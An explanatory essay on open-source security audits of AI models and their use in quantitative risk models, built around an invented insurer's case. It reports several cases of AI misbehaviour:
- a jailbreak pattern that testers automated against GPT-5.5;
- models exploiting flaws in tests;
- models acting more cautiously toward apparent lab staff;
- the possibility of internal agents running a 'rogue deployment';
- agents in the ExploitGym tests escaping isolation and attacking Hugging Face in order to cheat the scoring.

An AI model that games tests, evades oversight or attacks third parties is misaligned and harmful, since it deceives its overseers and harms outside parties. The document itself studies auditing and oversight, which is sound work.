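# Open-source security audits of AI models and their use in risk models

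## What a model audit is and what a risk model adds

A security audit of an AI model tests, by a stated procedure, whether the model and its safeguards resist attack and what harm the model could help someone do. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on data to produce text or computer code in response to requests. Safeguards are measures that stop it from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers before users see them. A risk model uses the conclusions that audits report to estimate how much harm to expect in the world, in units such as dollars a year.

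Auditing AI models and modelling their risks are both young practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

### A claim and an outsider who has to check it

Suppose a company sells access to a model and states that the model will not help attackers break into computer networks. An insurer wants to know whether to believe the claim. The company has run its own tests, but it profits from the sale, so the insurer wants a third-party auditor's assessment.

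Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as a formal review of conformity with standards, policies or procedures. Under either definition, the auditor needs something to check against, and the company's sentence is too vague to use as written. "Will not help" could mean that the model lacks the skill to break into networks, or that it has the skill but safeguards stop the model from using it.

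OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes capability claims from safeguard claims, which call for nearly opposite tests. An auditor measuring capability tries to prevent refusals, because a model that refuses a hacking exercise gets a low score that has nothing to do with its skill. Safeguard tests measure those refusals. An auditor who confuses the two may report a skilled model with strong safeguards as an unskilled one, a conclusion that will prove wrong once someone bypasses the safeguards.

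An evaluation is a test or set of tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For the insurer, it might consist of giving the model fifty hacking exercises with known solutions and counting how many it solves. The audit includes evaluations, but it also includes document review, interviews and checks, such as confirming that the version tested is the version on sale. If the tested version had a stricter filter than the one customers get, even a faultless evaluation would mislead the insurer.

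In red-teaming, people or programs test a model by attacking it. They look for requests that get past its safeguards ("jailbreaks") and change tactics as they learn. OpenAI reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 and found one attack pattern that got the model to give forbidden help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the pattern automatically from one turn to the next. A tester who only submitted the same requests from a list, without the attack, would have learned much less about what a determined adversary could get.

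The phrase "we red-teamed it" still carries little information by itself. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate of harmful answers depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed adversary and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. If the auditor reports a bypass rate of 2% (the share of attempts that got past the safeguards), the insurer should ask whether it came from an afternoon of copied prompts or a month of expert work.

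### Three meanings of "open source"

In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and share the code. In AI auditing, people use the term for three different things.

An audit method is open if anyone can reuse its published steps, criteria and report format. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, offers a free test method in its *AI Testing Guide*, though it still classes the guide as an incubator project.

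Testing tools are programs that put questions to a model and score the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), names two, Inspect and Moonshot. Both come with many public benchmarks (standard test sets).

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and alter. Bengio and colleagues reserve "open source model" for a fuller release that also includes components such as source code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people use, study, modify and share the model. They add that people still disagree about which of these components a release must include.

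An open-source audit protocol has an open method and normally relies on open tools. The model under audit may be entirely closed, running on the company's servers, where the auditor sees only requests and answers. Publishing a model's weights does not show how well the company tested it.

Publishing a model's weights changes what there is to audit. Anyone who has the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without the company's filter. A promise that the model "will not help" therefore offers little assurance after release, and the audit shifts towards what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues restrict their framework to closed-weight models, partly because access is often not a problem with open ones and partly because the safeguards and governance differ. This is a significant omission, since the *International AI Safety Report*'s *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight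 models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

An audit method should not be completely open. If test questions are public, they end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators to prefer private or new tasks where they can. The protocol can still be open if the auditor publishes how it chooses, runs and scores the questions but keeps the questions themselves private.

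### How a model differs from ordinary software

Someone who audits ordinary software can read its source code, which specifies what the program will do. If a login routine fails to check the password, the fault is in particular lines. A developer corrects those lines, and the auditor runs the same test again to confirm the repair. This work can still be slow and difficult.

A language model has source code too, but most of it describes arithmetic on very large tables of numbers, and the model's behaviour depends on those numbers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe such models as "grown" from data and computing power, without a complete blueprint of their internal logic. They contrast this with a web search engine, whose developers can explain what individual files and lines do and can investigate why a given result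 came up. No line in a language model contains the rule against writing intrusion tools, so the auditor has to infer from samples of behaviour whether anything like that rule exists and how firm it is.

Results vary between runs because a model normally picks each next word partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and then give a working answer. Results also depend on how much computing power the tester uses and on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and chances to retry. In one set of UK AI Security Institute cyber tests that OpenAI cites, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million, so such scores are lower bounds on what a model can do. Scores can also be too high. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, first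 estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

A model that behaves differently depending on who seems to be asking is harder to deal with. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), reports an experiment in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave the model the same tasks while presenting different identities. The effects were small on average, but answers to supposed employees of AI laboratories tended to be more cautious. A recognizable auditor may therefore see more cautious behavior than an attacker would. Ordinary software can also cheat on tests, as Volkswagen's engine software did on emissions, but in that case someone had written the code that cheated,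 and investigators could find it.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold. If the company retrains the model's refusals or gives it a web browser, the auditor's 2% figure describes the previous version. Developers of ordinary programs can compare two versions line by line, but retraining may slightly change a great many of a model's weights, and a list of the differences is almost no help in understanding its behaviour.

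Penetration testing, an authorised simulated break-in, is still useful for checking the company's account system, the code that runs its filter and the servers that hold the weights, because these are all ordinary software.

### From a test score to expected harm

The insurer now has a bypass rate and still cannot set a premium. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as the harm that arises from a particular sequence of events, and calculate it as a product of three terms. For attacks on networks, in its simplest form:

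**expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of break-in, 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year, which is the baseline risk with no useful help from AI. If AI help attracts more attackers, raising attempts to 1,500, and also raises the success rate to 3%, expected harm more than doubles to $22.5 million because the two 50% increases multiply. The uplift, or increase over baseline, is $12.5 million.

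That sum does not include the auditor's 2% bypass rate. (The 2% in the baseline is the success rate of break-ins.) An attacker who gets past the safeguards has obtained some text or code, but must still enter the network, avoid detection and do something profitable there. The model's help changes little if the step it helps with was never an obstacle. The test also does not measure how many people want to attack or how much their victims stand to lose.

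The score can mislead even about what it measures, because attackers can try repeatedly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* update, sophisticated attackers in 2025 tests got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would correspond to a success rate of only about 7% per attempt, which would look reassuring in an audit's results.

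Touzet and colleagues state that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. Much current practice measures only capabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and attach precautions to each threshold, without measuring the risk itself. They contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can compare an estimated failure rate with a limit of that kind, but no such limit exists for a benchmark score.

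Multiplying guesses can produce a figure that looks more reliable than the guesses behind it. The simple product of averages is also exact only if the three factors vary independently, and they probably do not, since skilled attackers tend both to succeed more often and to choose richer victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the frequency term into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and models nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm above baseline, and no one of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the nine. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but they argue for publishing them so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. That seems a good reason, and a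 forecast of tenfold damage is also much easier to prove wrong than a forecast of "significant" damage.

### The parts of a protocol that exist

As of December 2026, auditors have parts of a protocol but no agreed open one that covers an audit from end to end. Krywko found in September that they had no standard for what a rigorous audit entails.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a public manual for one stage. It covers, in order, setting objectives, choosing existing tests, designing the procedure, getting the model's best performance, and running and debugging the code. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of models that use tools over many steps, studies of how much AI helps human users, and the interpretation of results. These topics make up most of the insurer's question. The guide points to other public documents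 on some of them, including METR's example protocol for testing AI agents.

Brundage and colleagues describe a design for the whole audit, including assurance levels that grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves, though they offer it as a long-term vision, not a manual. OpenAI lists what a test report should disclose, from the exact system and budget to the checks for cheating. The list is sensible, even though outsiders audit OpenAI itself. Murray and colleagues provide a six-step risk method for the last stage.

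Lawmakers have begun to regulate who may audit AI, but have set fewer rules for how audits are done. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises two California acts of September 2026. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI rules must register. The acts prescribe some of the report's contents, but each auditor files its own operating procedure, and no company has to commission an audit.

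Audits vary just as much in practice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes arrangements from November 2026 that give METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. Each has a different task. For example, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations. An outsider could learn a lot from all four reports and still be unable to compare them with each other or with an audit of a rival company.

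Put in working order, the available parts give an audit these steps:

1. Choose the scope, the criteria and the level of assurance.
2. Agree the auditor's independence and right to publish.
3. Secure the access, data and computing power that the tests need.
4. Check the model's files, origin and training history.
5. Test the safeguards and the dangerous capabilities.
6. Turn the results into estimates with stated uncertainty.
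7. Feed those estimates into a risk model.
8. Report the conclusion, with the conditions under which it lapses.

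## Choosing the scope, the criteria and the level of assurance

Before testing, the auditor and the client must agree on what to examine, which threats matter, what counts as a pass and how certain the conclusion must be. Suppose the company in the insurer's case sells a model for writing software. Customers use it through an API that their own programs call, or through a coding agent that edits files and runs commands for them. The company still claims that the model will not help attackers break into computer networks.

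### Model, system or company

The auditor could examine the model alone, the system that customers use, or the whole company. The system includes the model, its standing instructions, filters and tools, and the rules that decide which model handles each request. An audit of the company also covers unreleased models, computing hardware, staff and how managers make decisions.

Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean a wrong conclusion reached by treating a part as representative of the whole. An audit report can mislead the insurer in this way even if every statement in it is true. For instance, the auditor might test the company's flagship model and find it well guarded, while a business partner has a preview version with looser filters. Or the company might relax a filter after the audit, which changes the risk even though the model is the same.

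Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses to write an intrusion tool may still write every component of one if an attacker's program splits the job into innocent-looking requests. If a company protects its public interface well but its stored weights badly, a thief can steal the weights and run the model without any of the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

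The same mistake can also overstate a product's risk. A model with dangerous hacking skills may pose little risk when it is deployed behind strong controls, and a report on the model alone would not reflect those controls.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of an audit and combine evidence about its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware records matter because unexplained use of computing power may point to an undisclosed training run. Evidence on governance helps an auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, for example by showing who wrote a safety document and what incentives they had.

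The argument is persuasive, but a wider scope makes the audit's measurements less precise, even as it brings them closer to what the client cares about. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each widening, from model to system to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance.

For the insurer, the deployed system is probably the smallest sensible scope for an audit, because that is what a criminal with an ordinary account would attack. If the policy also covers theft of the model, the scope has to include the company's own security. If the weights are open, the bare model matters most.

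### Turning a threat into a testable claim

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks that an audit should cover into four categories:

- Intentional misuse, as when a criminal has the model write an intrusion tool.
- Unintended system behaviour, such as a coding agent permanently deleting a customer's files.
- Information security, which covers theft of the model or of users' data, and tampering with either.
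- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI systems, such as emotional dependence.

They compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms. The list's categories covered every incident that involved a frontier system (one no more than a year behind the best) and caused very significant harm. This is decent evidence that the list covers past harms, but the database cannot include kinds of harm that have not happened yet. The list deliberately omits slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

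A risk category is too broad to test. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) advises developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, identify foreseeable misuse and its impacts, and use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities. It makes sense to do the testing last, because a tester who starts with the available benchmarks will measure what they happen to cover.

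For the insurer, the harm is a payout after a criminal breaks into a policyholder's network. The auditor works backwards from the payout to the theft or encryption of data, then to the criminal's movement through the network, and then to the break-in, which may have exploited a software flaw. The model could help with any of these steps, so the auditor asks whether the criminal would have managed each one without it, and keeps those where its help would make a real difference. Suppose the auditor chooses the step of writing a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to gain entry.

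The harm can also supply the pass mark. Take the invented figures used earlier: 1,000 attempted break-ins a year, of which 2% succeed, at $500,000 each. Suppose that a criminal who gets a working exploit from the model succeeds 6% of the time, and that the insurer will tolerate $1 million a year in extra losses. If criminals get the exploit in a share *s* of the attempts, then:

**extra loss per year = 1,000 × s × (0.06 − 0.02) × $500,000 = s × $20 million**

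The insurer's limit is therefore *s* = 5%, where *s* is the share of break-ins for which the criminal gets the exploit, however many requests that takes. If each criminal makes ten independent tries, the safeguards must block about 99.5% of tries to stay within this limit. At a bypass rate of 2% per try, 18% of the criminals get the exploit within ten tries, which costs the insurer about $3.7 million a year.

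The 6% is a guess, and the calculation ignores any new criminals the model attracts. The calculation is still worth doing before the tests because it shows the auditor roughly how strong the safeguards need to be and whether to count single attempts or whole campaigns.

The company can now replace its vague promise with a testable claim: *a tester with the skills of an ordinary cybercriminal, spending up to one day per target on the system as sold on 1 December, will get a working exploit for no more than 5% of the targets in the test set.* The claim specifies the system, the adversary, the effort, the outcome and the limit. If the company leaves any of these open, it can later choose a value that lets it pass.

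The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum for testing effort by requiring testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. For example, spending an afternoon typing requests into the model is not enough if the scenario involves a criminal gang with custom software.

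Other threats need different tests. For accidents, the claim might be that an agent told to repair one folder changes nothing outside it in 1,000 runs. For theft, it might be that copying the weights to an unregistered device always sets off an alert, which a tester can check with a dummy file. Emotional dependence is harder to test because it develops over time, so a few weeks of testing the model will not reveal it. Barrett and colleagues recommend tracking important risks even when nobody can measure them yet, so an auditor who cannot find a testable claim should list the threat as untested and give the reason.

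### Four levels of confidence

An auditor can check the same claim quickly or thoroughly, and anyone who relies on the report needs to know which. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss | Estimated cost |
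|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
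| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That no wholly new evasion method exists and well-studied cryptography holds | Exactly those two things | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests through the API, switches some of the filters on and off, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. The auditor might then state that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. If the company doesn't mention a second, more dangerous system, the auditor will probably never find out about it.

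An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, compares the company's written policy with records of its decisions, and confirms that the tested model is the one on sale. These checks should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results.

An audit must reach AAL-3 to catch most deliberate deception. At this level, the auditor can examine everything the company does, follows major decisions as the company makes them, and uses records of computing power to look for undisclosed training. At AAL-4, the auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat, so they use tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and suggest that governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

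The level of assurance describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusions, so an audit can give a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only AAL-1 was immediately achievable, and they counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets, and they thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside evaluators provide the deep access that AAL-2 needs, although access alone is not enough for an audit.

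Some testing is much less thorough than AAL-1. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, NPR reported. It narrowed its assessment as a result.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. The leading group might include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the best at the time. They do not match levels to particular uses. They concede that under some standards in other fields, an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit.

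The insurer has to judge how much it would lose if the conclusion were wrong, and how strong the company's motive is to hide something. For a small policy, AAL-1 may be enough. Neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 addresses deliberate concealment, so an insurer whose main worry is concealment should charge for the remaining uncertainty or decline to insure the company.

### OWASP's levels measure the controls

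OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* also has numbered levels, which grade how demanding the security controls are. They are easy to mistake for AALs because OWASP describes them as indicating "the depth of security assurance".

Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, from the integrity of training data to monitoring, and assigns each requirement to a level. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that face customers, handle personal data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends it as the minimum target for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other targets that attract sophisticated attackers.

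One requirement is that the credentials an AI agent uses to identify itself change on a defined schedule. An auditor could read the schedule, check the logs to see whether the credentials changed, or watch the system for a year. These methods give different levels of confidence that the company meets the requirement, so a report should state both the OWASP level and the assurance level. "Meets OWASP Level 3, checked at AAL-1" may mean only that the company's documents describe the right controls, whereas "fails OWASP Level 1, checked at AAL-3" gives the insurer reliable evidence that the company does not meet even the basic requirements.

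The OWASP standard is a natural source of criteria for an open protocol, since anyone may reuse it and OWASP intends every requirement to be testable. OWASP states that the standard is not a method for assessing risk, so a company that meets all 191 requirements still has no estimate of the harm that remains. Requirement numbers can change between versions, so an auditor who cites one should also cite the version.

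### What laws, codes and pledges require

The auditor's criteria may come from the company's own claims, a technical standard such as OWASP's, or a law. As of late September 2026, no law required third-party evaluation of AI models, according to NPR.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models may cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. The EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025), sets out one way to meet those duties. The Commission has said that, for companies that sign the Code, it will concentrate on whether they follow it.

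Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation and ordering corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025. The EU has postponed its rules on "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) treats these as separate from the rules on general-purpose models.

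The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to develop risk scenarios, model each systemic risk with state-of-the-art methods and estimate the probability and severity of harm. This is very close to what the insurer wants. However, the estimate need not contain a number, and nobody can calculate a premium from a risk described only as "moderate", or as "unlikely" but "high impact".

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. A model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different risk scenario, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks exceed the reference model's by at most a negligible margin or a minor one that adds no material risk, and no other known difference would materially raise the risk. This exception is reasonable for a cheaper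 version of a model that evaluators have already examined, but a much more capable successor should not qualify.

The other exception applies if the company looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint any. It must then count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. That condition is sensible, but the company decides how much the uncertainty matters. The Code is looser still about protecting the model weights, and calls for outside security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate.

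California relies on disclosure. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a company could apparently comply by reporting that none did.

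The act still gives an auditor a criterion with legal weight, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. The framework's subject matter is narrow, though, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs a coding model step by step seems to fall outside that definition, so the insurer cannot assume that a framework written for the act covers its main concern.

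On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised four layers of control. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* lists these as internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord carries no legal weight. It sets no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it does not specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply.

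Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This does not include assessing whether the controls were designed to provide enough protection. A filter built to stop crude requests can work as intended even if a patient attacker gets past it every time. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in December 2026, but auditors cannot enforce a bill that has not passed.

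The most practical of these documents for day-to-day audit work has no legal force either. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls for an independent audit at least once a year and for policies that trigger further audits after significant changes such as retraining. Auditors should list all the company's models, compare the list with the logs of training jobs, and choose a sample to examine. This takes little effort and helps auditors avoid looking only at the flagship model. They should also confirm that the models underwent adversarial testing before release, and that someone retested them after the repairs.

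An auditor can check most of these items from records alone, which is a weakness. The guidelines call for evidence that the company tests its model against attack and properly mitigates what it finds, but their sections on audit and application security set no maximum bypass rate. The auditor and the client have to set that figure, as the insurer did with its 5%.

### A scope statement for the coding model

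The insurer and its auditor might agree on the following, with invented details:

- **System:** version 4.1 of the coding model, reached through the public API and the coding agent, with the filters and tools that customers had on 1 December 2026.
- **Threat:** criminals of ordinary skill who want to break into the networks of mid-sized businesses.
- **Capability test:** with refusals and filters off, the auditor counts how many of 100 private targets the model can exploit. There is no pass mark, because the purpose is to learn how much the safeguards have to hold back.
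- **Safeguard test:** with everything switched on, testers who spend up to one day per target get a working exploit for no more than 5% of targets.
- **Security controls:** the Level 1 and Level 2 requirements in the chapters on agents and on adversarial robustness of OWASP's standard, version 1.0.
- **Assurance:** AAL-1, over six weeks. The auditor takes on trust that the company has supplied the version on sale.
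- **Expiry:** after six months, or sooner if the company retrains the model, changes a filter or gives the agent a new tool.

The auditor should list in the statement what it does not cover. It excludes the company's older models, which may refuse less reliably and which a criminal could choose instead. It also excludes versions that customers have trained further on their own data. State-backed hackers are out of scope, so a pass is little evidence that the model would withstand an attacker with a large budget and months to spend.

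It also tests only one way the model could help an attacker. A model that writes no exploits might still write convincing phishing emails, which can also get an attacker into a network. If most of the insurer's past claims began with such emails, the auditor has chosen the wrong step to test and should start again from the harm before testing anything.

Theft of the weights is another omission. A theft would make the 5% result meaningless, but the capability count would still be informative, which is a good reason to pay for both tests.

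Finally, the statement does not cover accidents. If the agent deletes a customer's files while trying to be helpful, the insurer will have had no warning from these tests. A policy that pays for such losses needs a separate statement about accidents and a test of it. If the company will not agree to this, the insurer can exclude those losses.

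## Agreeing the auditor's independence and right to publish

The insurer will read its auditor's report but will never see most of what the auditor sees. What goes into the report depends on the contract between the auditor and the company that makes the coding model. If the company can delete results, or end the audit and keep it secret, the report may mislead the insurer even when the testers are honest and competent.

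Before testing begins, the parties should agree who pays, what happens if the company withdraws, who sets the questions, who may redact the report and how the auditor discloses conflicts of interest. Most of these contracts are private, but the non-profit METR publishes many details of its own terms, including their weaknesses, so its work provides much of the public evidence on how such clauses work in practice.

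### Who pays

If the company pays, the auditor has a reason to please it, because the company can hire someone else next year. That pressure grows if the contract withholds the last instalment until the company accepts the report. An insurer would probably see no sign of this term in the finished report, which would contain rather mild criticism and not mention a fee. It is better for the company to pay a fixed fee in full before it sees any results, and for the auditor to publish the amount.

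METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept a significant amount of free model use, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. In one inquiry at OpenAI in 2026, its investigators used about $400,000 of free credits. That is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire audit at the lowest assurance level, so a company can contribute something of value to an auditor it does not pay.

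Donations can support a large evaluator. As of August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. But donors and the evaluators they support choose their own subjects, and METR studies whether developers are losing control of their AI agents. An insurer that wants to know how often ordinary criminals get a working exploit cannot rely on a donor-funded evaluator to study that question.

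A proposal in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic funding as unpredictable and insufficient, and recommends that frontier AI companies pool their resources in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene its founding members and provide the initial funding. A pool would stop a company from punishing its own auditor by withholding the next fee. But the industry would still be paying, so an evaluator that annoyed several members might worry about its next grant unless outsiders decided who got the money.

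In the insurer's case, a simpler solution is for the insurer to pay for the audit. It loses money if the report is too favourable, so it wants an accurate one. The company still controls access to the model, so the remaining clauses must address that.

### What happens if the company withdraws

METR's largest exercise to date, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), shows why this clause matters. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text of their reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

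METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report, which METR wrote. They received a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval, so this arrangement gave it more independence.

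The main finding was that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation or kept it running if people tried hard to shut it down.

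The report begins with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, no company removed anything important to the conclusions. METR decided what counted as important and calls this a subjective judgement. Companies did remove several details that supported METR's key claims, but METR did not mark these redactions because it did not think the conclusions depended on them.

Each company could also withdraw unannounced, for any reason, until it approved the release of its non-public information. Four companies took part to the end. A fifth could have joined, disliked its private report and left without readers knowing. There is no sign that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out from the report.

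If a company can withdraw from an audit silently, an insurer cannot tell why a report is missing. Suppose that ten companies commission audits and the two heading for a bad result withdraw. The insurer sees eight favourable reports and may conclude that the whole industry is sound, because it cannot distinguish the two that withdrew from companies that never hired an auditor.

The remedy is to publish the scope statement and expected completion date on the first day. If the company later withdraws, the auditor publishes a dated note of the stage the work had reached, and the company may add its reasons, which could be innocent. Some companies would refuse these terms. METR let companies withdraw silently because its work depends on good relations with them, and that may have been a reasonable concession to get four rivals to join a pilot with no established template. An insurer does not need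 to make the same concession, since it can decline to write the policy.

### Who sets the questions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

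OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
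3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. It was a fair question with an informative answer, because ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope, so readers learn how the test contributed to it but not how OpenAI's training did.

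The parties also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar conduct during training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. An insurer pricing a policy for OpenAI would want to know about nearly all of this. METR states the exclusions clearly, but someone reading in a hurry might still take the report for a verdict on OpenAI's security.

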